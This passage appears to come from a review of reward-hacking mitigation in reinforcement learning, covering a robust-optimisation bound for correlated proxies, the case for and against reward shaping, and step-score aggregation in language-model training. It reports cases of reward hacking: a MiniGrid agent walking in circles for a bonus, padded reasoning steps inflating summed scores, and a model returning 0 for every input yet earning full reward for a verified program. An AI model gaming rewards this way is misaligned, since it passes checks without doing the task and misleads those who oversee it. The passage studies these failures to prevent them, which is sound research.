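Robust optimisation does not require the designer to know the exploit. It starts from a less strict definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares with that of Skalse and colleagues. Under this definition, training on a proxy counts as reward hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true return than some reference policy, such as the one already in use, and the proxy is correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the reference policy.

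Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They prove that its true gain over the reference policy is at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much its visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. For P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.46 if r = 0.9. If r = 0.4, it is −0.52, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

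The researchers tested the method in five environments, including traffic control, a simulated pandemic and language-model training. Its worst-case returns were better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, and its true returns were roughly similar. However, nobody has a principled way to choose r, and the researchers picked the value with the best worst-case return. The guarantee also fails when the policy enters situations that the reference policy never encounters. The researchers excluded such runs from the evaluation and reported separately how often these situations occurred.

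This is a serious limit for tasks where progress rewards matter most. If the reference policy never completes the task, its completion reward is always 0 and correlates with nothing. Completing the task for the first time also means entering states the reference policy has never visited, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. The method is better suited to improving a policy that already works.

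### Whether to add shaping at all

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of language-model training, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. They consider sparse rewards harder to hack because there are fewer ways to earn them. The MiniGrid results support this to some extent, since a single small bonus was enough to make an agent walk in circles.

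The survey also gives the main argument against relying on an unshaped reward. Although such a reward is hard to exploit, a model sampling long chains of reasoning may never receive it. On DoorKey-8×8, agents seldom succeeded without shaping but almost always did with handwritten bonuses, so safety alone would not justify choosing the unshaped reward there.

Whether a reward is exploitable also depends on how its terms are combined. According to the survey, Cheng and colleagues found that adding up a model's scores for each reasoning step caused reward hacking, and that valuing each step by the lowest score still to come reduced it substantially. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding ten easy steps at 0.9 raises the total by 9 but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

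A sparse reward does not protect against a wrong specification. In Tan's experiment, the model that returned 0 for every input earned the full reward for a verified program. It received no progress reward for verifying part of the program, so removing every shaping term would not have prevented this, but reading a few of the answers revealed it.
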